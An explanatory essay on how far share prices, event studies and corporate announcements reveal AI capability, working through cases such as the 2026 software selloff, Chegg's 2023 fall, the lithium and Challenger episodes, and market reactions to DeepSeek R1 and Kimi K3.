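# Reading AI capability from market prices and corporate announcements

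## What a price or an announcement can tell us about AI capability

Investors, journalists and governments often treat share prices and company announcements as evidence of how capable artificial intelligence is. Few outsiders can test a leading AI system properly, whereas anyone can look up a share price, and the people who set it have money at stake. Most of them want to learn about frontier capability, which is what the most capable AI models existing at a given time can do, whether or not the public can use them. Prices and announcements are only indirect evidence of that, and some events in 2026 showed how weak the connection can be.

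Early in the year the AI developer Anthropic released a set of plug-ins for its office assistant, Claude Cowork, and enterprise software shares fell across the board. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, attributed the fall to investors' panic that such tools would make subscription software obsolete. Information Age put the repricing (a large change in the market value of a company or sector within days) at about US$1 trillion of lost value in the main American software index since 28 January. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, but no share price clearly moved because of it. Anyone ranking the two events by share prices alone would have badly misjudged which was the greater technical feat.

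### From capability to price

A share price depends on frontier capability through a chain of five links: what a model can do, whether it is useful to someone who will pay for it, how fast customers adopt it, who keeps the profit, and how heavily investors discount future profit.

Investors see only part of what models can do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Fortune (2026), the system ran on an unreleased internal model, and at one point 10,000 sub-agents were working on different parts of the problem. Outsiders could hardly have traded on an ability they had never seen. The first story to circulate wrongly credited one of Anthropic's models, so even the public account took a while to become accurate.

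Solving a harder problem is not necessarily more useful. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI claims, made this point two days after the Riemann news. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn: "Solving RH doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". Marcus added that the proof relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and on a library of over two million lines of formalised mathematics. Contract negotiation has nothing comparable. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view, in remarks that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He argued that the methods should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including AI research. If Yudkowsky is right, the proof matters a great deal for future profits, though indirectly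 rather than through the sale of theorems.

Customers may be slow to adopt AI even when it is capable. During the software selloff, Wedbush Securities analyst Dan Ives called the fall "extremely overblown", arguing that many customers would not put their data at risk until moving to AI became safer, S&P Global reported. Ives could be right about that even if the plug-ins were as capable as the investors who sold feared.

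A company's share price also depends on value capture, the portion of a technology's benefits that the company keeps as profit. If a rival offers the same ability for less, customers keep most of the benefit, and the developer's profit may fall even as the technology improves. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, make this a current concern for Anthropic and OpenAI. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*, pointed out that users can run such models on their own machines instead of paying for subscriptions. Because value capture differs between companies, the same advance can raise some share prices and lower others. Investors who sold software shares in February were largely guessing which companies would lose revenue.

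The last link is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which investors mark down money that arrives later. It enters through the standard formula for the price of a share:

P = Σ E[CFₜ] / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here P is today's price, E[CFₜ] is the cash investors expect the share to pay its owner in year t, r is the discount rate, and the sum runs over all future years. Capability affects the price mainly through expected cash flows, and its effect on them depends on usefulness, adoption and value capture. Inferring capability from a price therefore means trying to recover one unknown from a number that depends on five.

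A share price can move independently of AI capability. Suppose a share will pay $100 once, ten years from now. At a discount rate of 8%, it is worth $46.32. If the rate rises to 10%, its value falls 17% to $38.55, even though no AI model has changed. Now suppose the rate stays at 8% and the company's model becomes twice as capable, but a free rival matches it the same week, so investors still expect $100 and the share is still worth $46.32.

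The first case is common in real markets. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 2.02%, and the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices lost about 7.7%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) attributed the selling to worries about further interest-rate rises by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Traders now thought a quarter-point rise in December was nearly certain. If investors' discount rate rises from 8% to 8.25%, a payment due next year loses 0.2% of its value, one due in ten years loses 2.3%, and one due in thirty years loses 6.7%. (A central bank sets short-term rates, and the rate that investors apply to distant profits usually moves by less.) Companies whose profits lie mostly in the future, such as AI developers, therefore lose the most value. Philip Jefferson,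 the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said that same day that the AI buildout was adding to inflation. AI progress that leads to more construction could therefore, in principle, raise interest rates and push AI shares down.

Four days later, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had the largest one-day gain in market value on record, though no new model had prompted it. Its shares rose 31.48%, adding nearly $1 trillion, after its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). Huang had resigned less than two weeks before, and the jump won back much of what the shares had lost since, as Hong (2026) explained in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*. Nvidia's chips had not changed between Friday and Monday, so the gain doesn't measure anything an AI system could do that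 Monday. A chief executive may affect which chips will exist in five years, and through them what future models can do, but that is a guess about the future.

### Why prices move on surprises

A share price reflects expected cash flows, so it already includes whatever investors expect to happen. Suppose a successful model launch would be worth $10 a share to its developer, and investors give it a 70% chance of success. The price then includes $7 for the launch, so it rises by only $3 if the launch succeeds and falls by $7 if it fails. In general, if success is worth V a share and investors put its probability at p, success raises the price by (1 − p) × V.

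A share price can therefore fall on the release of the best model ever built, if investors had expected a better one. Rapid progress that everybody foresaw would cause no jumps at all. A quiet market is consistent with either stalled technology or rapid progress that investors expected, so readers need to know what investors expected beforehand to tell which it is.

Metaculus forecasts for when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved pointed to the 2040s in July and to about 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz allows that many forecasters don't update old forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. A prediction market then gave a rough measure of the surprise. The price of a contract that pays out if somebody settles P versus NP (whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve) before 2028 rose from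 5% to over 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks that the rise overshot, but also that 5% had been too low.

Anthropic's shares hardly moved in after-hours trading, by Marcus's account. The difference makes sense because the prediction contract pays out on the mathematics alone, which is the first link of the chain, while the share pays only for what survives all five. The share price is also poor evidence because much else was affecting it. Associated Press' *U.S. stocks open lower as tech sell-off continues and Anthropic falls 9%* (2026) reported the shares well down on Friday morning, hours before the proof appeared. In the next session, on the Monday of Huang's return, Anthropic missed the rally in other AI shares. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) connected the slide with rising interest rates and a wider technology selloff. These other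 influences could have masked a small gain from the proof.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and the likelihood ratio

An executive can say directly what a model does, so readers don't have to infer it from profits, but the executive may gain from being believed. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it falsely carries no extra penalty for the speaker. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still inform to the extent that speaker and listener want the same thing. A company selling shares or subscriptions to its listeners does not fully share their interests.

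A costly signal is an act or statement that would be hard to produce for someone whose claim was untrue. Alpöge and Claude published their proof as a file that a computer could check, and the volunteers who maintain Lean and its library confirmed it, as Mowshowitz notes. Producing that file required a proof, whereas a company without one could have issued the same press release.

An expensive signal is credible only if it costs more for those who lack the quality in question, as the economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 about job applicants and their degrees. A company that spends billions on data centres partly meets this condition, because managers who privately expected no demand would expect to lose the money. But managers who sincerely overrate their technology will spend just as freely, so the spending is evidence of what they believe, and they may be wrong.

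Some acts that look revealing are ambiguous. Reuters reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sold about 3.37 million shares for a little over $280 million the day after the company's debut. The sale could reflect private doubt, but founders with most of their wealth in one company tend to sell some of it whatever they think of its prospects. The price also works out to about $83 a share, the offer price, which would fit a sale arranged as part of the offering.

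The likelihood ratio puts a number on this kind of reasoning. It is how much more probable a signal is if a claim is true than if it is false. With invented figures for a company announcing that its model can do an engineer's job:

Probability of the announcement if the claim is true: 0.9; if the claim is false: 0.6.  
Likelihood ratio: 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

A listener who began at even odds should move only to odds of 3 to 2, or 60%. A ratio of 1 would mean that the announcement carried no information. A costly signal is valuable because fewer companies with a false claim will send it, which raises the ratio. We can test a price move the same way, by asking how often these shares would have fallen this far in a week when AI had not advanced.

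### Two views of what a price contains

How one fills in such numbers for prices depends on what one thinks markets do, and economists have long disagreed about this.

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices pass on knowledge that no single person holds. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises and users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Eugene Fama gave the idea its modern form in 1970, defining a market as efficient if prices fully reflect the available information. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that this cannot hold completely, because nobody would do research if prices already contained everything and they couldn't earn back its cost. The gap between prices and the available information must be wide enough to make research profitable. That gap is plausibly wider for AI than for,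 say, supermarket sales, because judging a new model takes scarce expertise and developers keep some of the evidence to themselves.

Hayek's tin example also shows why even an efficient price is hard to use as evidence about AI. A tin buyer can act sensibly without knowing why the price rose, but someone trying to learn about AI capability needs to know the reason, which the price doesn't reveal.

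In *Narrative Economics*, a 2017 lecture and later a book, Robert Shiller borrowed from epidemiology to argue that economic stories spread from person to person like infections, then peak and fade. Along the way, they change what people buy and sell, whether or not they are true. AI is well suited to this kind of spread because it comes with vivid stories about machines taking over whole professions.

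The two views predict different price reactions to AI news. If prices pool information, they should move quickly when a fact first becomes public and not when it is merely repeated. Shares of the companies with the most revenue at stake should move most, and the moves should not reverse predictably. If prices follow stories, they should move with public attention, sometimes without any new fact. Shares of companies that merely share a label with those hurt by the news should fall too, and part of the move should fade as people lose interest.

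One episode seems to fit Shiller's view well. Brown reported in *Weekend*, a newsletter of the technology publication The Information, that a piece of science fiction set off a stock selloff. The piece was a "thought exercise" by Citrini Research, an investment research firm, on what AI agents might do to the economy. A made-up scenario contains no news about any model. But a defender of efficient markets could reasonably reply that working out the consequences of known facts takes effort, so readers can have a real reason to revise their estimates when someone does that work for them. Checking whether prices recovered after the excitement passed, without fresh news to explain the recovery, would help decide between the two explanations.

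Both views can also be true of a single event. After the plug-ins came out, shares in the legal publisher Thomson Reuters fell. The fund manager Mike Archibald said that legal work brings in a good part of the company's revenue, and that sometimes the market "just shoots first and asks questions later", according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. On this reading, traders had a sensible reason to sell the stock but had not yet worked out how much damage to expect.

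Prices probably deserve more trust on some questions than on others. Trading moves money, and with it influence over prices, from people who judge badly to people who judge well. This works best when similar bets come up often and are settled soon, as with bets on a software company's sales next quarter. It has had much less chance to work for bets on what AI systems will be able to do in fifteen years, because none of those bets has been settled yet.

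## Measuring how much of a price move belongs to an AI event

Before inferring anything about frontier capability from a price move, an analyst has to work out how much of the move would have happened without the AI event. The standard tool, the event study, compares an asset's return (its percentage gain or loss) around the date of the event with the return expected without it.

Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll gave the method roughly its modern form in 1969. They studied stock splits, in which a company replaces each share with two or more cheaper ones. A split creates no wealth, yet share prices seemed to rise around the time it happened. They noticed that companies often raise their dividends at about the same time, and once they allowed for that, the split explained very little of the rise. AI announcements raise the same problem because companies rarely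 announce one thing at a time.

### How an event study works

The first step is to identify when investors could first have traded on the news. If a company makes an announcement after the market closes on Monday, the event day is Tuesday. The analyst then chooses an event window, the days around the event over which to add up returns. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, notes that researchers usually include at least the day of the announcement and the day after.

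Next comes an estimate of how the share normally behaves. Most researchers use the market model, which they fit to daily returns from before the window, for example the previous 120 trading days:

R = a + b·Rₘ

Here R is the share's return on a given day, and Rₘ is the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500. a is the share's average drift, and b measures how strongly the share follows the market. A share with a b of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5% on a day when the market falls 1%. The estimates of a and b exclude the event days so that the event doesn't affect what counts as a normal return.

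The abnormal return is the part of the actual return that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

AR = R − (a + b·Rₘ)

If the window covers several days, the analyst adds up the abnormal returns to get a cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. The last step is to compare it with σ, the standard deviation of the share's unexplained daily moves during the estimation period. Independent daily noise grows with the square root of the number of days, L, so the test statistic is

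t = CAR / (σ·√L)

If the noise follows a bell curve and the event had no effect, t falls outside ±1.96 about one time in twenty. Economists conventionally call a t outside that range statistically significant.

MacKinlay illustrated the method with 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. When earnings beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, the shares returned an average of 0.965 percentage points more that day than the market model predicted. The standard error (a measure of the noise in that average) was 0.104 points, which gives a t-statistic of 9.28. When earnings missed by more than 2.5%, the shares returned 0.679 points less than predicted, with a t-statistic of −6.93. When earnings were within 2.5% of the forecast, the difference from the model's prediction was indistinguishable from zero. The reactions to good and bad news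 were statistically clear but small, averaging less than 1% of the share price.

### A worked example: Chegg in May 2023

Chegg sells online study help to students. After the market closed on Monday 1 May 2023, Chegg told investors that it had seen "a significant spike in student interest in ChatGPT" since March, and that this was now affecting its growth in new customers. BNN Bloomberg gave that day's closing share price as $17.60. On Tuesday the shares fell 48%, according to Publishers Weekly.

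The other four inputs to the calculation are assumed values: drift a = 0, b = 1.2, a 1% market fall that day, and daily noise σ = 4%.

Expected return: 0 + 1.2 × (−1%) = −1.2%  
Abnormal return: −48% − (−1.2%) = −46.8%  
Test statistic: −46.8 / 4 = −11.7

The assumptions hardly matter. With a market fall of 2%, a b of 2 and noise of 8%, the abnormal return would still be −44% and the test statistic −5.5. (For moves this large, adding up daily percentages goes wrong. A share that loses 48% one day and gains 48% the next ends up 23% down, so analysts compound the returns instead.)

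So investors learned something important about Chegg that day. The price move doesn't show which part of the news they reacted to, because the release contained a good deal of confounding news, meaning other price-relevant news in the same event window. Chegg forecast revenue of $175 million to $178 million for the next quarter, below the $186.3 million Wall Street had expected, according to Fox Business' *Chegg shares tank on CEO’s AI warning*. It also withdrew its full-year forecast and reported a 7% fall in quarterly revenue, Fortune (2023) noted. Then the investment bank Jefferies downgraded the shares from "buy" to "hold", and two other firms cut their ratings, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Chegg Stock Crashes on ChatGPT Competition* (2023).

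Timing helps separate the effect of the analysts' downgrades from the effect of Chegg's announcement. BNN Bloomberg reported that the shares had already touched $10.91 in after-hours trading on Monday, 38% below the close, so most of the fall probably came before the analysts reacted. Timing can't separate the revenue forecast from the remarks about ChatGPT, because they arrived together. But the middle of the forecast was only about 5% below expectations, and a company can miss by that much without losing half its value. Investors must have lowered their estimates for many later years too, and ChatGPT is the obvious reason.

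A fall in Pearson's shares on the same day supports this reading. *Investors pile into Pearson after AI causes crash* (Evans, 2023) reports that the British education publisher lost 15%. One quarter of weak sales at Chegg would hardly matter to Pearson's shareholders unless the cause also threatened Pearson. But investors may have sold Pearson simply because it was also an education company, and Evans quotes City experts who thought the fall had made the shares a bargain.

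Even if ChatGPT explains nearly all of the fall, Chegg's statement was news about adoption, the third link in the chain from capability to price, rather than about what ChatGPT could do. Anybody could have tried ChatGPT on a homework question since OpenAI released it the previous November. The fall therefore marks the day investors learned that students were switching, five months after the release.

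Chegg's later results supported the investors' judgment. EdScoop's *ChatGPT continues to hurt ‘homework helper’ Chegg* found the share price still near $9 later in 2023, and annual revenue fell from about $767 million in 2022 to about $618 million in 2024. In early 2025 the company sued Google, arguing that AI-written summaries in search results were keeping students away from its site, so ChatGPT was not the only AI product involved. But AI doesn't account for most of long-term shareholders' losses. EdScoop puts the share price at $113 at its peak in February 2021 and $25 at the start of 2023, and most of that fall happened before ChatGPT existed.

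### What is too small to detect

Almost any method would have detected Chegg's fall, but most AI events move prices far less. Suppose a share's daily noise has a standard deviation of 2%, the lower of the two levels that MacKinlay considers. A one-day abnormal return then has to exceed 1.96 × 2%, or 3.9%, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $39 billion. A model release that added $30 billion to its value would be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise.

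Averaging over many events lowers the threshold. If N events are independent, the noise in their average is σ/√N, so the threshold is 1.96 × σ/√N. With 2% daily noise:

| Events averaged | Average move needed to pass the test | True effect that would pass four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The last column is higher because a true effect exactly at the threshold is detected only half the time, as noise pushes the measured average below the threshold as often as above it. MacKinlay calculates that the power of a test, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, is 17% with one event and 99% with twenty when the true effect is 2%. With 4% noise and a true effect of 0.5%, 200 events give only a 42% chance.

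Halving the smallest effect a study can detect takes four times as many events, and there have not been hundreds of major model releases. A finding that one release had "no significant effect" on a share price therefore rules out only a large effect.

Price moves are even harder to attribute for newly listed companies. When the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Anthropic's shares had been trading for two days, so there was no earlier period from which to estimate a, b or σ. For new listings, researchers can set a to 0 and b to 1, which means subtracting the market's return from the share's. MacKinlay advises doing this only when necessary, because it can bias the result. The analyst also still has to guess σ, how noisy the share normally is. This is another reason not to read much into the shares' quiet reaction to the proof.

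### Where the choices go wrong

Investors often learn part of the news before an announcement, so a one-day window misses the part of the price move that came earlier. In MacKinlay's earnings data, companies with good news had already gained about 1% beyond the market model's prediction in the twenty trading days before the announcement, roughly as much as on the day itself. News of AI releases probably leaks at least as much, since developers let selected customers try models early and test results circulate online.

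Reactions can also come late, as when chip shares fell a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. A longer window catches both early and late moves but adds noise. Over twenty days, daily noise of 2% accumulates to 8.9%, so a single event has to move the share by 17.5% to be statistically significant at the 5% level. MacKinlay finds that a two-day window works well, with little loss of statistical power, when the only doubt is whether the news came before or after the market closed.

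Overlapping events cause two separate problems. If two developers release models on the same day, no event study can divide the move between them. And if one release hits 25 software companies at once, the analyst doesn't have 25 independent observations, because the shares tend to move together for other reasons too. With a correlation of ρ between each pair of shares, the noise in the average is

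σ·√[(1 + (N − 1)·ρ) / N]

For 25 shares with 2% noise and a correlation of 0.3, the threshold is 2.2%, almost three times the 0.8% in the table. Adding more companies barely helps, because the threshold can never fall below 2.1%. One remedy is to treat the group as a single portfolio and measure how much it normally moves.

The bell curve only approximates real returns, which include more extreme days than it predicts. News can also make a share more volatile without pushing its price in either direction. Rank tests depend less on the bell curve because they use only the event day's position in an ordered list of days. Permutation and time-shift tests, which rerun the analysis on dates without an event, also depend less on it.

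The worst mistake may be to pick events because prices moved. A share with 2% daily noise will cross the 3.9% threshold by chance on about 12 of the 250 trading days in a year. AI news now appears daily, so a journalist looking for an explanation can find an AI story for each of them. If an analyst searches a whole year for the most striking day, a fair threshold for that day is about 7.4%. It is better to list the events before looking at prices, for instance every major model release by a given set of developers. The list has to include the releases that nobody remembers the market reacting to.

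### The metal in the hydrogen bomb

Prices have occasionally revealed a technical fact that outsiders did not know. In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the American military, wanted to know which metal the new hydrogen bomb used. The engineers refused to tell him. By his own account, he looked up which companies made the candidate metals in a government yearbook and then followed their share prices. Shares in one of them, the Lithium Corporation of America, rose more than the rest, and the metal was indeed lithium. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", but RAND had him withdraw it within days.

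The memorandum is lost, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) reconstructed the study from old newspaper prices. It compared Lithium Corporation with producers of beryllium, thallium and thorium. Lithium Corporation's shares rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the first American test of a lithium-fuelled bomb. Three weeks after the test they were at $13.125. Over all of 1954 they gained 461%, compared with 61% to 64% for the other three companies and 43% for the Dow.

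The story has several weak points, most of them apparent from Newhard's own evidence. Alchian remembered the price rising to about $13 by December, before the test, but it didn't reach that level until late March. He may have misremembered the price or written the memorandum later than he thought, when more was public. The secret had also partly leaked. *Popular Science* speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs, and on 28 January 1954 the *Wall Street Journal* called it the key to a new top-secret bomb. Lithium Corporation also had good news from its ordinary business. Makers of grease and ceramics were buying more lithium, and in late November 1953 the company reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year earlier.

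Alchian compared price levels by eye. Struby (2024) ran a formal test in *Explosive returns*, and its result depends on the choices described above. With January to July 1953 as the estimation period, Lithium Corporation's cumulative abnormal return became significant in mid-November 1953. That was shortly before the earnings report, so people trading on the earnings before their release could have caused it. If the estimation period ends in June, the result is significant only at the 10% level. If the estimation period also includes April to December 1954, the result mostly disappears until the end of March 1954. Struby points out that these later months may themselves contain the effect of the bomb tests, which would make them a poor guide to normal returns.

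Comparing several candidates also makes a false alarm more likely. If four unrelated candidates each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 19% chance that at least one will stand out for no reason. The market's answer was correct, but the statistical case for it is much weaker than the anecdote suggests.

### The faulty part in the Challenger

The Challenger case has better timing. The space shuttle exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the news reached the Dow Jones wire eight minutes later. Four listed companies were the main contractors. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, compared their returns that day with the previous three months:

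| Company | Role | Return on the day | Distance from its average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | −11.86% | 6.5 |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | −3.25% | 1.9 |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | −2.48% | 1.4 |
| Lockheed | Ground support | −2.14% | 1.6 |

More than four months later, a presidential commission blamed the seals on Morton Thiokol's boosters, which had lost their flexibility in the cold. The pattern was less clear at first, because the other three shares fell by between 5% and 9% within half an hour of the explosion before recovering much of the loss. The exchange had halted trading in Morton Thiokol because sell orders far exceeded buy orders, and an observer at noon would have learned more from that halt than from the prices.

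The economist John Q (2005), in *Crowds and market caps*, proposed a more mundane explanation. Any accident would have grounded the shuttle, and that would hurt a rocket specialist more than three large, diversified companies. The journalist James Surowiecki, who had made the case famous, replied that Morton Thiokol also made salt, chemicals and car airbags. Maloney and Mulherin's figures partly support Surowiecki. NASA accounted for 18% of Morton Thiokol's sales and between 9% and 12% of the others', which would justify a fall of about 4.5% in Morton Thiokol's shares rather than the actual 12%.

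Maloney and Mulherin also argue that the market priced the damage accurately. Morton Thiokol lost about $200 million in market value that day, and its later costs from the accident were roughly the same. The match is less certain than it appears because $150 million of those costs is an estimate of profit on a contract for which the company later chose not to compete. They also could not find out who brought the information to the market. They found no insider trades recorded that day, but junior engineers, who knew about the seals, did not have to report their trades.

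A reader of John Q's post raised a simpler possibility, that traders saw a fiery explosion and sold the company that made the fieriest part. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a partial test of this. According to figures quoted in the same discussion, Alliant Techsystems, which by then owned Thiokol, fell the most among the listed contractors. It lost about 11.7%, almost exactly as much as Morton Thiokol had in 1986, while Lockheed Martin lost about 3%. Suspicion later fell on foam from the external fuel tank, which a Lockheed Martin unit had made. Surowiecki agreed that the market had been wrong, and thought traders had relied on their memory of the earlier disaster.

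### What these cases needed

Both successes had a short list of possible answers, each tied to a different listed company. The answer also mattered a great deal to that company's profits. Newhard left out DuPont, Monsanto and Westinghouse because they were too large and diversified for one metal to move their shares. In both cases, some people also knew or strongly suspected the answer and could trade on it or tell others. Columbia met the first two conditions, but the engineers were much less sure what had gone wrong, so traders had little information beyond their memory of 1986.

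People retell the lithium and Challenger stories because the market turned out to be right. Nobody has compiled the cases where prices pointed to the wrong company, so we can't estimate a success rate from these two successes and one failure.

Questions about frontier capability usually fail the first condition. "How capable is this unreleased model?" does not have a short list of possible answers that each correspond to a different stock. Many of the developer's employees may know the answer, which satisfies the third condition, but if the developer is part of a company like Google, the share price also reflects advertising and many other businesses. The method works better for narrower questions, such as which of four publicly traded suppliers has won the order for a part in a new AI chip. In that case there are few candidates, the order may be a large part of the winner's sales, and engineers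 at several firms already know the answer.

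## Working out what a market fall was about: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by roughly $600 billion (Nusca, 2025). A week earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. An event study would easily detect a fall that large, but it couldn't show whether investors were reacting to how good R1 was, how little it cost or something else. The cross-section of returns, meaning which companies gained and which lost, is better evidence of what they were reacting to.

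### Predicting who should lose

The procedure is to list the possible explanations of a fall, write down which companies should lose under each, and only then look at the returns. The order matters because an analyst who has already seen the returns can make almost any story fit them. For a fall that follows the release of an AI model, the list might look like this:

| Explanation | Chipmakers | Big buyers of chips, such as Amazon and Meta | Rival model developers | Ordinary companies that use AI |
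|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI needs less computing than investors thought | Large losses | Small losses or gains | Mixed | Gains |
| One more developer has caught up with the leaders | Little change | Little change | Large losses | Small gains |
| Spending on AI will not pay off | Large losses | Losses | Losses | Little change |
| Interest rates or the risk of war have risen | Losses | Losses | Losses | Losses |

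A fall in Nvidia's shares doesn't show whether investors expect cheaper computing or wasted spending, because both would hurt chipmakers. Amazon's and Meta's share prices are more informative, since cheaper computing would lower those companies' costs, while wasted spending would leave them with data centres they can't fill profitably. More than one explanation can be true at once.

### Two falls of the same size

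Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the January fall with one in July 2026, when another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Both models came close to the best of their day. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, and K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests that the firm Artificial Analysis runs. The main American share indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but the losses fell on different companies:

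| | January 2025 (R1) | July 2026 (K3) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX index of chip shares | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |

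In January the chipmakers lost heavily while Amazon and Meta rose slightly, as we would expect if investors thought computing would become cheaper. Taboga interprets the fall as a response to news about the cost of producing AI, and therefore about how many chips the world would need. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model writes) for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also put the computing cost of training R1's base model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Stanford's AI Index had estimated $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

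The last column of the first table provides another check. In *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, Zhao (2025) studied American companies that neither develop AI models nor supply the hardware. Among these, companies whose managers had discussed generative AI on earnings calls in 2023 and 2024 gained 1.2% relative to the rest between 21 and 28 January, after adjustment for general market movements. The AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6%. If investors had decided that AI was worth less, these likely users of AI should not have gained. Their gain is small, and the companies' returns are not independent of one another. But Zhao found no such gain when sorting companies by how often managers mentioned tariffs, or when using the days just before the release.

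The returns show what investors believed, which may have been wrong. As Taboga notes, DeepSeek supplied most of the cost figures, and analysts later doubted them. So the fall in Nvidia's shares is decent evidence that investors came to expect cheaper computing, but much weaker evidence that computing had become cheaper.

K3 was a different kind of product. Taboga compared both its price and the cost of running the whole Intelligence Index with it, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses to reach an answer:

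| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of running the index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | $4.40 | $712 |

K3's tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it used so many of them that the full set of tests was only 29% cheaper. It was also the slowest model in Taboga's comparison. K3 seemed unlikely to reduce demand for chips, since Max Weinbach, an analyst interviewed by Ji and Pedone in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, said that running it well took Nvidia racks costing $4 million to $6 million each. Taboga therefore concludes that investors learned from K3's release that there was one more credible supplier at the existing price. This would hurt rival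 developers most, especially those with no other business.

### How well the second reading holds up

Zhipu and MiniMax were not yet listed in January 2025. Their shares might have fallen then too if they had been, so the table can't show that losses shifted from chipmakers to Chinese rivals. Among companies with prices in both periods, the main differences are that Nvidia fell much less the second time and that Amazon and Meta went from small gains to clear losses.

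The losses at Amazon and Meta don't fit the new-supplier explanation very well. They look more like the result of doubts about whether AI spending will pay off (the third row of the first table). *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports that Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, described the trading in Tokyo and Taipei in those terms.

Price competition from K3 also doesn't fully explain Zhipu's fall, because Zhipu's own model cost less than a third as much per output token. Before K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model. According to The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment*, Goldman Sachs attributed the falls at Zhipu and MiniMax to worries about volatile pricing and about how long any Chinese developer could keep its lead. On that view, Zhipu's shareholders had been paying for a leading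 position that the company lost when K3 came out.

Taboga argues that Alibaba and Tencent escaped the fall because they have assets a rival can't copy by publishing a model, such as cloud services and huge customer bases. That is plausible, but Gordon (2026) mentions in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* that both companies had also invested in Moonshot, and K3's success presumably made those stakes more valuable. Both companies also earn most of their money elsewhere, so their shares would have moved little in any case, much as DuPont's would have in the lithium study.

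Percentage losses exaggerate how unusual Zhipu's fall was. In June its shares had risen 32.8% in a single day after it released GLM-5.2, the South China Morning Post reported. If the standard deviation of daily returns is 10% for Zhipu and 3% for Nvidia, Zhipu's 35.1% fall over two days was about 2.5 standard deviations for a two-day move, while Nvidia's 17% fall in one day was 5.7 for a one-day move. These standard deviations are assumptions, but under any reasonable ones Nvidia's fall in January 2025 was more unusual.

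### What else happened in July

Taboga presents all these returns as descriptions rather than estimates of what the models caused. They are raw price changes, not abnormal returns. Each window was in an earnings season, and the July window also overlapped with a wider repricing of chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Other news can hide the effect of a release as well as add to it, so the falls aren't upper limits on that effect either.

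The windows also differ in length. Taboga measures from the close on the first day to the close on the last, so the R1 window covers one trading day (Monday 27 January) and the K3 window covers two (Thursday 16 and Friday 17 July). Splitting the K3 window into separate days makes K3 look less important.

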